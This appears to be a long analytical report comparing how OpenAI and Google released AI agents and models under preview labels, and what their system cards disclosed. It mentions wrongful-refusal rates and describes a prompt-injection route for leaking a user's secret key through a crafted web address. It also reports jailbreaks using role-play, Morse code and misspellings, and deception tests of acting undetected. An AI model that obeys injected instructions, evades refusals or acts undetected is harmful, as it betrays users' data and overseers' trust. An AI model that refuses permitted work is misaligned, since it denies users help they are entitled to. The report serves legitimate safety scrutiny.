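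Two weeks later, on February 21, OpenAI opened the preview to Pro subscribers in Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, the UK and most other places where it offered ChatGPT (Engadget, *ChatGPT's AI agent Operator is now available for most Pro users*, 2025). The European Union and several neighbouring countries followed on March 13 (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries*, 2025). OpenAI does not appear to have published any safety results to support either expansion, or to have said what it had changed after the egg purchase.

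OpenAI dropped the restriction by country but still limited access to Operator by price. BGR's *ChatGPT Deep Research Rolls Out To More Premium Plans* noted that OpenAI had brought deep research, its other new agent, to cheaper subscriptions while Operator stayed on the $200 plan. So OpenAI apparently thought Operator needed a narrower audience.

On March 11, OpenAI offered the underlying model to selected developers through its API, again as a research preview, and added a section on the new risks to the system card. Developers could run the model outside a browser, where a successful prompt injection might affect the whole computer. They could also rewrite the model's standing instructions, which made its refusals easier to bypass, and automate spam or fraud in greater volume. The model completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark on which Anthropic's best reported result had been 22%.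 OpenAI described the model as not yet highly reliable for automating tasks on an operating system.

Developers tested the interface for OpenAI by attempting jailbreaks and looking for harmful mistakes and missed confirmations. OpenAI reported that the existing safeguards helped but did not prevent all errors and misuse, and it gave no rates. It kept its checks for prompt injection and sensitive websites, expanded its monitoring for abuse, and supplied a ready-made isolated environment. OpenAI recommended using that environment but did not require it, so developers had much the same responsibilities under this version of the preview as under Anthropic's beta.

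### The o3 version

On May 23, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3, a stronger reasoning model. It released the new version globally, still as a research preview and only on the Pro plan, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* (2025). Developers using the API stayed on the GPT-4o version.

OpenAI documented the change the same day in a five-page addendum to the system card for o3 and o4-mini. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework was by then in force. OpenAI (2025) carried over o3's ratings of "below High" in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement because the new Operator had received little extra training and had no direct access to a command line or coding environment. OpenAI also checked that the model scored below o3 on biological tests. It did not report repeating the replication test, although the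 new base model was stronger and the January result had depended on repeated failures with code and long strings. The framework no longer tracked autonomy as a category.

The everyday safeguards improved modestly. The model now asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should, up from 92%, and in every financial transaction in the test set. These confirmation results, published three and a half months after the egg purchase, are the closest thing to a follow-up on it that OpenAI published. Wrongful refusals fell from 30% to 13% on a test of agent tasks. Susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one of the 31 scenarios. OpenAI left the separate monitor unchanged.

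One comparison in the addendum looks wrong. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of common jailbreaks, the addendum lists scores of 0.97 for the new Operator and 0.37 for the old one. But the January card listed 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for GPT-4o. The two documents label the measure differently, so a change in method could explain the discrepancy, but OpenAI may have copied the wrong column. If it did, resistance to jailbreaks improved less than the addendum suggests.

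### ChatGPT agent and the High classification

The preview ended when OpenAI absorbed Operator into a larger product. ChatGPT agent, launched on July 17, 2025, combined Operator's browser with the research abilities of OpenAI's deep research tool. It also had a text browser, a command line with limited network access, and connections to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. OpenAI opened it to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, though not yet in the European Economic Area or Switzerland (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Enterprise and education customers received it on August 8, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). OpenAI said the separate Operator site would close within weeks.

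OpenAI described the new agent as in its early stages but did not call it a research preview. It acknowledged that the extra tools and broader audience made the "overall risk profile" higher than Operator's. The preview was meant to prepare for this wider release, and the launch post includes one finding from almost six months of use, that many of the requests people made to Operator were better suited to deep research. That finding helped OpenAI design the product, but it is not evidence of safety. OpenAI could have reported how often the monitor paused the agent, how many of those pauses involved real attacks, or how often users complained of unapproved purchases, but its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on launch day, contains no such figures from the preview.

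The ChatGPT agent system card contains a far larger framework assessment than the Operator card. OpenAI decided to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, although it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI argued that a series of small gains could carry a model across. The Safety Advisory Group, which the Operator card does not mention, recommended the classification and later found that the safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently.

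The test results were mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that ChatGPT agent performed at about o3's level, except on tasks that depended on finding and combining many sources, where it did better. On ten very hard biology questions chosen because they required extensive literature searches, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts who used a version without refusals rated its answers close to a specialist's, but found it less reliable at carrying out tasks with tools. In another study, contractors without a background in biology took two quizzes on biological agents. On one quiz, they scored 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% with search engines and other ordinary resources. On the other, they scored about the same either way. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, so it cannot exclude a smaller one.

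In January, OpenAI could plausibly justify Operator's inherited ratings by arguing that control of a cursor added little to what GPT-4o knew. SecureBio's findings suggest that by July, the ability to search, read and compare many sources made a model more useful for dangerous biology, even where its underlying knowledge had barely changed. A base model's rating is therefore weaker evidence about an agent whose tools help it gather and combine information than about one whose tools only let it click.

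Because of the classification, OpenAI added safeguards that Operator had not needed. It trained the model to refuse to help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable assistance on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. An automated filter checked all traffic and passed any biological content to a second model, which decided whether an answer was safe to show. OpenAI also banned users who sought dangerous help, and it offered selected researchers rewards for finding jailbreaks.

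Outside organisations tested these protections extensively. Over four rounds of testing and repair, the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, found seven universal attacks, which are single methods that work across many forbidden requests. OpenAI reported patching all seven. FAR.AI, an independent research organisation, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial weaknesses, but judged it more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

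### How the successor compared with the preview

On the risks that had justified the preview in the first place, the successor was not clearly safer. OpenAI published these results for the three versions in the July card:

| Test of the model's behaviour | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
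| Resisted attempts to leak data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisted attempts to make it fetch data and leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator on four of the five tests, and OpenAI was releasing it to many more people. The gap in confirmations is tiny. OpenAI believed the test understated the agent's true rate, and reported that the agent asked before every financial transaction in a separate test of critical actions. The drop in refusals of high-stakes financial tasks, from 98% to 89%, is harder to dismiss. So is the result for fetching and leaking data, since the new agent could reach connected services as well as websites where the user had logged in.

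The injection results measure only the model, and OpenAI added other defences to the product. It kept confirmations, monitoring and watch mode. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory so that attackers could not extract stored information about a user, and it restricted the command line to downloading images and certain datasets. Most subscribers could send the agent only 40 messages a month. These measures may well have made the product safer than the model alone. But OpenAI did not publish a success rate for attacks on the complete system, and it said it might later revisit watch mode, the command-line restrictions and the block on memory.

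OpenAI also changed what it disclosed when the preview ended. For Operator, it had published the monitor's recall and false alarms, and the rate of mistakes on typical tasks. It published neither for ChatGPT agent, and it withheld details of the prompt-injection red teaming to avoid guiding attackers. A detection rate would hardly help anyone design an attack, though concealing specific attacks is reasonable. The July card did, however, include the first published data-theft results for the two Operator versions. Early subscribers had not known that the original model, on its own, resisted only 58% of attempts to make it fetch and leak data.

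OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's hacking and software engineering skills and found them comparable to o3's, but it again reported no replication test. The new agent had the command line that Operator had lacked, which could remove much of the difficulty with copying strings and editing code. The restrictions on network access probably limited the danger in this product, but they are not evidence of what the model could do without them. The January test had been designed to measure that by running Operator before OpenAI added its safeguards.

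## OpenAI's deep research, released to a limited group without a system card

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a second agent on February 2, 2025, ten days after the release of Operator. OpenAI launched it for the same $200-a-month Pro subscribers, but this time without a system card. OpenAI published the card 23 days later, when it opened deep research to cheaper plans.

Deep research answers a question by searching the web and writing a report with citations, which takes 5 to 30 minutes. It reads web pages and PDFs, tries a different line of search when one fails, and runs Python code for calculations or charts. OpenAI intended it for investigation, and Operator for purchases and other real-world actions. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, a then-unreleased reasoning model, which OpenAI had trained further on browsing tasks.

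In the launch post, OpenAI did not call deep research a research preview or a beta. It restricted access by price and capped use at 100 queries a month. It reported capability results, including a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Its earlier o1 model had scored 9.1% without browsing or coding tools. OpenAI warned that the agent could invent facts and often failed to convey its uncertainty, but the post included no safety test results and did not mention prompt injection.

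### From launch to system card

OpenAI widened access in steps and made two promises about the card along the way:

- February 2: Pro subscribers got access, except in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI said it would monitor the release and test further. If the agent continued to pass its safety checks, subscribers to the $20 Plus plan would follow in about a month.
- February 3: OpenAI added a paragraph to the launch post. It said that it had tested the model and rated it Medium risk, and that it would publish a system card when Plus users got access.
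- February 5: OpenAI opened the agent to Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.
- February 7: Before the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI reported on its voluntary commitments and promised a deep research card "before we expand access".
- February 25: OpenAI published the card and began giving access to Plus, Team, Edu and Enterprise users.

The February 7 promise appears in OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). By expanding access, OpenAI evidently meant adding cheaper plans, since it had added about thirty countries two days earlier. On February 25, the new users received 10 queries a month each, and OpenAI raised the Pro limit to 120, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Expands Access to Deep Research* (2025). OpenAI gave free users five queries a month on April 24.

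### Testing before launch, publication later

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, asked OpenAI about the missing system card and printed its formal reply in *We're in Deep Research* (2025). The reply's wording matches the February 3 addition to the launch post. OpenAI said it had carried out safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews on the early version of o3, and had rated it Medium. It said it had also tested the added risks of web browsing and introduced new safeguards, and would publish a card "when we widen access to Plus users".

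Mowshowitz also summarized how OpenAI understood its duties in general. By his account, the company does its framework testing before even a limited release, but considers itself obliged to share safety information only when a new model reaches Plus users, free users or developers using the API, and not when it reaches Pro subscribers alone. OpenAI's formal statement covers only deep research.

OpenAI's documents support the part about testing. In its February 7 update, OpenAI wrote that it verifies that safeguards have reduced risk to acceptable levels "prior to any model release". Its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* applies risk assessment to covered models deployed externally, and a release to Pro subscribers is clearly external. OpenAI does not appear to have published the other part, about when a system card is due, as a general rule.

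Separating the duty to test and safeguard a model from the duty to publish the results makes some sense. Tests and safeguards protect people even if nobody outside the company reads the results, and an internal review can stop a dangerous launch without a public document. But publication lets outsiders check whether the tests were any good and lets users decide what to trust the agent with. From February 3 to February 25, the public had only OpenAI's word that it had done the testing and a single overall rating.

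### Whether a $200 plan limits a release

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI a few months earlier, objected on launch day. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, he welcomed the agent but regretted the lack of a system card or any discussion of red teaming. He found the promise of further testing vague, since it could mean that OpenAI had run automated tests but had not yet started red teaming. He also asked whether the company would stop the deployment if later work produced a High rating. Brundage accepted the value of iterative deployment, but did not think it excused releasing just any product to people who paid $200 a month.

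OpenAI partly answered him the next day by confirming the testing and the Medium rating. Its web summary of the *Deep research System Card* (2025) later listed external red teaming among its pre-release work. OpenAI did not say whether it would have withdrawn the agent after a High rating, although its framework barred deployment at that level.

Mowshowitz argued that the Pro plan was not much of a restriction, because anyone with $200 could subscribe, perhaps through a VPN if their country was excluded, and could open more accounts to get more queries. He also pointed out that OpenAI had published a system card for o3-mini, a smaller model, two days before it released an agent based on the full o3.

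He considered the launch strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments, which he read as covering all significant public releases. OpenAI's launch post described deep research as "a significant step" toward artificial general intelligence, so the company could hardly have called it insignificant. It is more debatable whether a release to a paid tier is "public", but a plan that accepts any paying customer is closer to a public release than to a private trial. Still, the White House text sets no deadline for reports, so publishing the system card 23 days after launch did not clearly break it.

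Mowshowitz conceded that deep research was probably safe. He suspected that OpenAI had hurried it out in response to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though he stressed that nobody had confirmed this. He had some sympathy with the urgency, but he worried about how the company would behave later, under more pressure and with more at stake.

There were reasonable arguments for OpenAI's decision. The Pro plan was ten times the price of Plus, so it presumably had far fewer subscribers. The agent was slow, each user had a monthly cap, and OpenAI had finished its framework assessment before launch. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company's testing had also revealed ways to improve its methods, and it used the time before the wider release for further human probing and automated testing of selected risks. The card does not identify which results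 came from that period.

The cap's protection depended on the kind of harm. OpenAI reasoned in the card that a slow, expensive agent with low usage limits was poorly suited to mass persuasion campaigns. The same reasoning applies to spam and other abuse that needs volume. But someone looking for a missing step in making a pathogen, or for the address of a person in hiding, may need only one good answer, and 100 queries a month would be more than enough. Before the card was published, Pro subscribers could make ten times as many queries as Plus subscribers could afterward.

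Mowshowitz thought the boundary between the chat interface and the API was more important, presumably because software can send requests in bulk. OpenAI kept deep research out of its API when it widened access in February. According to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn’t bringing deep research to its API just yet*, the original wording of OpenAI's document linked this decision to its research on persuasion. OpenAI then corrected the text, saying the two were unrelated.

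Even if the small audience justified launching before testing was complete, it does not explain why OpenAI withheld the results it already had. The company could have published a short card on February 2 and extended it later, as it did with Operator's card when it gave developers access in March.

### What readers could not see until February 25

The single rating that OpenAI published on February 3 did not show that deep research was Medium in all four categories. OpenAI noted that it was the first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. Under the 2023 framework, a model's overall rating matches its highest category, so a model with one Medium and three Lows, such as Operator, would also be rated Medium overall.

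OpenAI based the cybersecurity rating on more than 100 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. Without web access, the launched model solved 82% of high-school challenges, 55% of college challenges and 47% of professional ones. With web access, the figures rose to 92%, 91% and 70%.

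Much of that rise came from the model finding published solutions online. When OpenAI looked at single attempts and removed those in which the model had found hints or answers, success on college challenges fell from 56.8% to 39%, and the remaining difference between the model with and without web access was within the margin of error. The improvement in hacking therefore came mainly from the new model rather than the browser. Even offline, the model scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the college challenges.

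OpenAI did not think the release posed a significant cyber risk to the general public. The challenges are much simpler than real attacks, and deep research could run code only in an isolated environment without internet access. But OpenAI also wrote that informing the world about these improved abilities was a necessary part of preparing for High-risk models. By that reasoning, OpenAI should have published the cybersecurity results on the day customers first got the model.

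The biology section contained a more serious warning. OpenAI rated the agent Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI also said several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to do so, which would warrant a High rating. Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, singled out this passage on the day of publication and called it slightly unsettling. OpenAI does not date the tests, so it is unclear whether it had reached this view by February 2.

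Biosecurity experts from Signature Science, a research contractor, used a version of deep research without the additional safety training to look for ideas for new biological threats. They found that o1 had been good at gathering relevant knowledge, while deep research could also connect scattered pieces of it. None of the 31 designs they analysed reached a high risk level, and the model could not produce an answer that was both new and technically feasible. With that training, the model reliably refused a set of detailed questions about creating biological threats.

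For ordinary users, the most useful missing information was about prompt injection. OpenAI tested five attacks, each of which tried to alter the final report, for example by making it advertise a website or give a random location. The published rates imply the following totals:

| Type of attack | Successful before safeguards | Successful after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 30 of 986 (3.0%) | 1 of 985 (0.1%) |
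| Text and images | 18 of 161 (11.2%) | 1 of 181 (0.6%) |

These rates are far lower than Operator's 23%, but the tests are not comparable because Operator's scenarios came from past failures. OpenAI also expected some real attacks on deep research to be more advanced than those in its tests.

All five attacks tried to corrupt the answer, and none tried to steal data, which OpenAI named as the other main danger. If a programmer included a secret access key in a question about code, a malicious page could contain an instruction to open a web address with the key added at the end. The attacker would then read the key in the server's records. To prevent this, OpenAI does not let deep research construct web addresses or visit arbitrary ones. This restriction should work even after an injection has fooled the model, but OpenAI published no test of how well it works.

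During those 23 days, Pro subscribers had no official warning to keep such keys out of their queries. The risk has probably grown since then, because in February 2026 OpenAI began letting users connect deep research to other apps, which may hold private data. The same update let users restrict searches to trusted sites, which would reduce their exposure to malicious pages.

OpenAI also tested whether the agent would compile personal information. Someone's address, relatives and habits may be online in different places, and an agent can put them together in minutes. OpenAI measured how well the model followed OpenAI's personal-data policies on 55 handwritten prompts and 200 synthetic ones. With safeguards, it scored 96% on the handwritten prompts and 98% on the synthetic ones, compared with 69% and 78% without safeguards. The people at risk need not be subscribers, so a high price does little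 to protect them unless it deters the person searching.

Red teamers got past some of deep research's refusals with role-play, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. On the StrongREJECT jailbreak benchmark, deep research avoided unsafe answers 93% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-4o and 99% for o1. Testers also compared the models' answers to requests for risky advice, such as help planning an attack. They judged deep research safer than GPT-4o in 59% of cases, but safer than o3-mini in only 45%.

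### The contrast with Operator

Operator and deep research came from the same company within ten days and went first to the same price tier:

| | Operator | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 23, 2025 | February 2, 2025 |
| Label | Research preview | None |
| First users | Pro subscribers in the US | Pro subscribers outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area |
| Underlying model | GPT-4o, already public | Early version of o3, unreleased |
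| Framework ratings | Medium for persuasion, low in the other three categories | Medium in all four categories |
| System card | On launch day | 23 days after launch |

OpenAI documented the agent with the provisional label more promptly than the one without it. It released GPT-4.5, a large general-purpose model, as a research preview on February 27 and again published a system card the same day (OpenAI, 2025). In these cases, the "research preview" label did not delay a card, though three launches are too few to show that it encouraged one.

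The price tier doesn't explain the difference either. If Mowshowitz described OpenAI's rule correctly, OpenAI published a system card for Operator in January even though the rule didn't require one. The rule would then be only a minimum, and a Pro subscriber could not have predicted from the label or the price whether a new agent would come with a card.

Operator could act in a user's accounts, which was a good reason to document it at once. But deep research was the more important launch for the severe risks that the framework covers. Operator's first users could already read about its underlying model, GPT-4o, in a system card published in August 2024. OpenAI had not published a card for o3, the model underlying deep research.

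The system card may have been late partly because deep research required more testing than Operator. OpenAI reused several of GPT-4o's ratings for Operator, but deep research needed a full set of tests and new methods to detect when the model had looked up the answers. OpenAI, however, attributed the timing to who had access.

### Later statements about when a card is due

Since then, OpenAI's public statements have tied the publication of safety findings to whether a model is "frontier", without mentioning subscription tiers. In April 2025, OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release", and listed deep research among the releases for which it had already done so. Either OpenAI counted February 25 as the release date, or it considers findings published three weeks after a release to be published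 "with" it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same week without a card. According to AllSides (2025), a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model". Developers could use GPT-4.1 through the API, so the rule that Mowshowitz reported would have required a card. OpenAI may have changed the rule within two months, or the rule may have applied only to frontier models from the start. The two positions give the company two reasons to omit a card at launch, one based on who has access and the other on how capable the model is. Google similarly delayed the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring.

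OpenAI released the finished o3 in April 2025 with the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, its first card under version 2 of the framework. Version 2 has only two capability levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the old Low and Medium levels had helped people compare models. Under the new scale, a rise from low to medium, like deep research's in cybersecurity, would not change the rating, and readers would need the detailed test results in the card to notice it.

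## Google's experimental and preview releases: Gemini 2.5 Pro and its browser agents

On March 25, 2025, a month after OpenAI published its late card for deep research, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model with no model card. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general reasoning model, not an agent, though Google later built agents with it. Its release led to the clearest public dispute over what a provisional label excuses, because Google cited the label as its reason for not publishing a card.

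### From "experimental" to general availability

Anyone could use the experimental version for free, according to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a campaign group. Google documented the model in steps:

| Date in 2025 | Stage | What Google published |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Experimental | Benchmark results, but no model card |
| April 16 | Preview | A short card without framework results |
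| April 28 | Preview | An updated card that mentioned unnamed outside testers |
| May 9 | Preview (new version of the model) | An updated card with framework results |
| June | General availability | A technical report, and a card updated on June 27 |

Google relabeled the same model on April 16. The benchmark scores in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came from the March 25 version, and Google confirmed in a footnote to the May update that the two names referred to one model. People had therefore been using the model for 22 days before Google published a card.

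Google's experimental releases can reach a wide audience. In December 2024, Google offered Gemini users worldwide an experimental version of an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*.

### Google's rule on documentation

According to PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on April 3 that Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it considered the model an experimental release. A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had completed development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", which are safety tests by staff outside the development team, before the release, and that more safety information was "forthcoming". Google did not claim that the experimental label excused it from testing. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*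 that Google first sent this statement on April 2 and still had not published a card a week later.

In its fullest statement of its reporting policy, at the top of the April card, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next to follow after the 2.5 series became generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, with one "coming soon". Under this policy, Google published no document for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the experimental stage, a short card at the preview stage and a full report only at general availability.

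A model that never leaves the experimental stage may not get a model card. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a note at the bottom says that Google released the model only as an experimental version.

Google could have published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, since by its own account it had finished its pre-release tests by March 25. Waiting had some advantages, because Google released a new version of the model in early May and a long report on the March version would soon have been out of date. But a card is easy to revise, and Google updated this one at least three times by the end of June. The public's need for a card also depends on how many people are using the model, not on how quickly it may change.

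Google's safety framework at the time also tied the approval of safety cases to general availability. That clause made no difference here, since Google found that the model had not reached a critical capability level.

Google was more cautious with Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for the same model. In *Gemini 2.5*, its announcement of improvements to the series, the company said it was taking extra time to run more frontier safety tests and consult experts because Deep Think was "defining the frontier". Yet Google had promoted the March release in similar terms, saying it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

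### The critics and Google's replies

Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, called the launch "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It argued that where companies regulate themselves, publication is the only way to enforce good practice, and that without a model card outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety tests. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to helping people build biological weapons. If Google's model was better than theirs, as many benchmarks suggested, the public had reason to ask whether it was also more dangerous.

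Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager" and saw signs of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two explanations he considered for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety testing, even by then, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

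Bankston also objected to Google's plan for one full report per model family. Developers often train an existing model further for a special purpose, such as coding, and the result can behave quite differently from the original. He feared that such versions might not get their own safety reports.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to:

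- define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible;
- publish safety reports on a set timetable for all future releases;
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, and say when they did so.

Under the first request, the experimental label would no longer have affected when a card was due. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its commitments. It added that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

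The White House and Seoul commitments set no deadline for reports, so it is hard to show that Google broke them by publishing late. Its silence about outside testers is harder to defend. Google promised in Seoul to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders were involved in its risk assessments. But in April it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American institute had tested the model. The updated card mentioned outside testers without naming them, and PauseAI found no names in later documents up to June. Google named the British institute in August, in one sentence that revealed nothing obviously sensitive, so it could probably have done so in the spring.

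### What the cards reported on severe risks

In the April card, Google listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests it had run, but gave no results. It did publish figures from automated tests of ordinary content rules, such as those against hate speech, but only as changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so readers could not tell how often either model broke the rules. The figures also depended heavily on the test. In April, Google reported an improvement of 12.6 percentage points in following instructions safely. In May, using revised tests, it reported 4.3 points for the same model.

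More than half of the 17 pages in Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* of May 9 deal with framework tests. Google probably added most of this material on April 28, because the reference to outside testers that PauseAI dates to that day appears in the part on weapons. The results for the March version covered four areas:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model gave more detailed and accurate answers than its predecessors, but did not consistently get a user through the most difficult steps.
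- **Cyberattacks:** on a new set of challenges based on real attacks, it solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Hard tasks were at the level of an experienced security professional.
- **AI research:** on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, its average score was 0.73, measured against a good human solution. The text of the card instead puts the model at 10–30% of expert performance. Google had recalculated the score and may not have updated the text.
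- **Deception:** the model passed 2 of 5 tests of acting without detection, and 2 of 11 tests of understanding and using its own situation.

Google concluded that the model had not reached a critical capability level in any area, and repeated this in the June technical report. But the model did reach an early warning level, or "alert threshold", in cybersecurity. At the corresponding critical level, a model could cut the cost of major cyberattacks at least tenfold. Google thought a model might reach that level within months, and said it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. The public learned of this about a month after first getting access to the model, or slightly later if Google added the results only in May.

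Google sets its alert thresholds well below the critical levels. If a model stays under a threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 had therefore made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before testing it fully under the framework and still have followed its own method.

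Google's documents do not settle whether it did. In the April card, Google wrote that it had carried out its evaluations "prior to release" and listed framework tests among them. In the May version, it dropped "prior to release" and moved the framework tests to a separate section. The change may be purely editorial, but neither version gives a date for the tests, which could have settled the question, and Google's statement to Fortune mentioned only development and assurance evaluations. Bankston's suspicion is therefore unproven.

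For the new version in May, Google repeated some of the cybersecurity tests because the alert threshold in that area meant it could no longer rely on the earlier margin. The new version solved two more medium challenges and one fewer easy one. The same card covered both versions, but Google relied on the March results for the other three of the four areas it had tested.

### Project Mariner, a "research prototype"

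Google publishes cards for models, whereas OpenAI published cards for the products Operator, deep research and ChatGPT agent. A model's card may omit the tools and safeguards in an agent built on that model. Google DeepMind's index lists no card for its browser agent, Project Mariner, or its coding agent, Jules.

Google introduced Mariner in December 2024 as a research prototype built with Gemini 2.0. It was a Chrome extension that interpreted the page on the screen and typed, scrolled and clicked for the user. At first, only trusted testers could try it. Google's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* says that Mariner could act only in the browser tab the user had open and asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases. Google was also training the model to put the user's instructions ahead of any hidden in websites or emails. An internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety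 Committee, helped identify the risks.

The announcement included a score of 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of everyday web tasks, but no attack success rate. This omission mattered less while only trusted testers had access.

In May 2025, Google opened Mariner to paying customers and moved it from the user's own computer to virtual machines in the cloud, where it could work on ten tasks at once in the background (ITdaily's *Google Rolls out Project Mariner*). According to Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, users had to be adults in the United States with a personal subscription to AI Ultra. Google kept the agent's label, describing it to these subscribers as "still a research prototype" on Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* page.

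Running Mariner on a separate machine gave the user's computer some protection, but Google weakened human supervision at the same time as it widened access. The original design had kept the user in front of the page while the agent worked, and nobody can closely watch ten tasks at once.

The help page describes three safeguards that resemble Operator's. Mariner was meant to ask before steps such as accepting terms of service or completing a payment, to refuse prohibited tasks, and to hand control to the user for passwords and card details. Google warned that the safeguards might not always work and told users to supervise the agent closely on sites with sensitive data. OpenAI had given its early users a similar warning but included failure rates. Mariner's users had no such figures, so they could not tell how often it failed to ask for confirmation.

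Google never removed Mariner's prototype label. It shut the agent down on May 4, 2026, about 17 months after introducing it, and moved its technology into the Gemini API and a newer product, Gemini Agent, according to Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026). If a developer fully documents only finished products, it can offer an agent like Mariner to paying customers for a year without full documentation and move the technology into other products.

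### Jules, from beta to general availability in 11 weeks

Jules works on software projects without constant supervision. It copies a developer's code to a virtual machine on Google Cloud, plans a change, makes it, and returns the result for review. Google showed it as an experiment in December 2024 and opened a public beta on May 20, 2025. The beta had no waiting list and was available wherever Gemini was (Korevec, 2025, in *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*). It was free, according to MSPoweruser's *Google’s Jules Coding Agent Hits Public Beta*.

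Jules's main safeguards were its virtual machine and the developer's review. Users received a plan, an explanation and a list of the changed lines, and could approve or edit the agent's actions. Google built isolation into Jules, whereas Anthropic had only advised developers to isolate its computer use agent. The virtual machine protects the developer's own computer if the agent runs something harmful. It protects the project less, because the agent needs access to the code and a developer in a hurry may approve a bad change.

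Google ended the beta on August 6. Its announcement, *Jules is out of beta!* (2025), reported that Jules had produced more than 140,000 public commits, or saved changes to code, in about two months. It also announced better planning, numerous bug fixes and paid plans with higher limits. These suggest that Jules is popular and has become more reliable, but they don't show how safely it handles hostile material in a project.

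When Jules left beta, it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro (InfoQ's *Google Launches Jules, an Asynchronous Coding Agent Powered by Gemini 2.5*, 2025). Google had by then published the model's full technical report, so users could at least read about the severe-risk tests of the underlying model. When the beta opened in May, they would have had only the preview card.

### The Computer Use model and the framework exemption

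On October 7, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro further trained to operate web browsers. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) announced it as a public preview for developers through the Gemini API. The model works from screenshots, as Anthropic's tool does, and the developer's program carries out its actions. Google had not yet optimised it to control a whole desktop computer.

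This time Google published a card on launch day, and it covered just the kind of specially trained version that Bankston had worried about. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025), the safeguards worked at several points:

- Google trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as purchases and downloads, and to follow developers' instructions to ask for confirmation.
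- A separate safety service checked each action the model proposed before the developer's program carried it out. It could block the action or require confirmation.
- Google blocked access to sites known for illegal or dangerous content.
- Google's terms prohibited developers from bypassing a confirmation where one was required.

The separate service is useful because it may catch a bad action even after a web page has fooled the model. The ban on skipping confirmations also goes further than Anthropic's 2024 advice to keep a person involved. However, Google could not see how a developer's program handled a confirmation request, so this safeguard depended partly on the developer's honesty.

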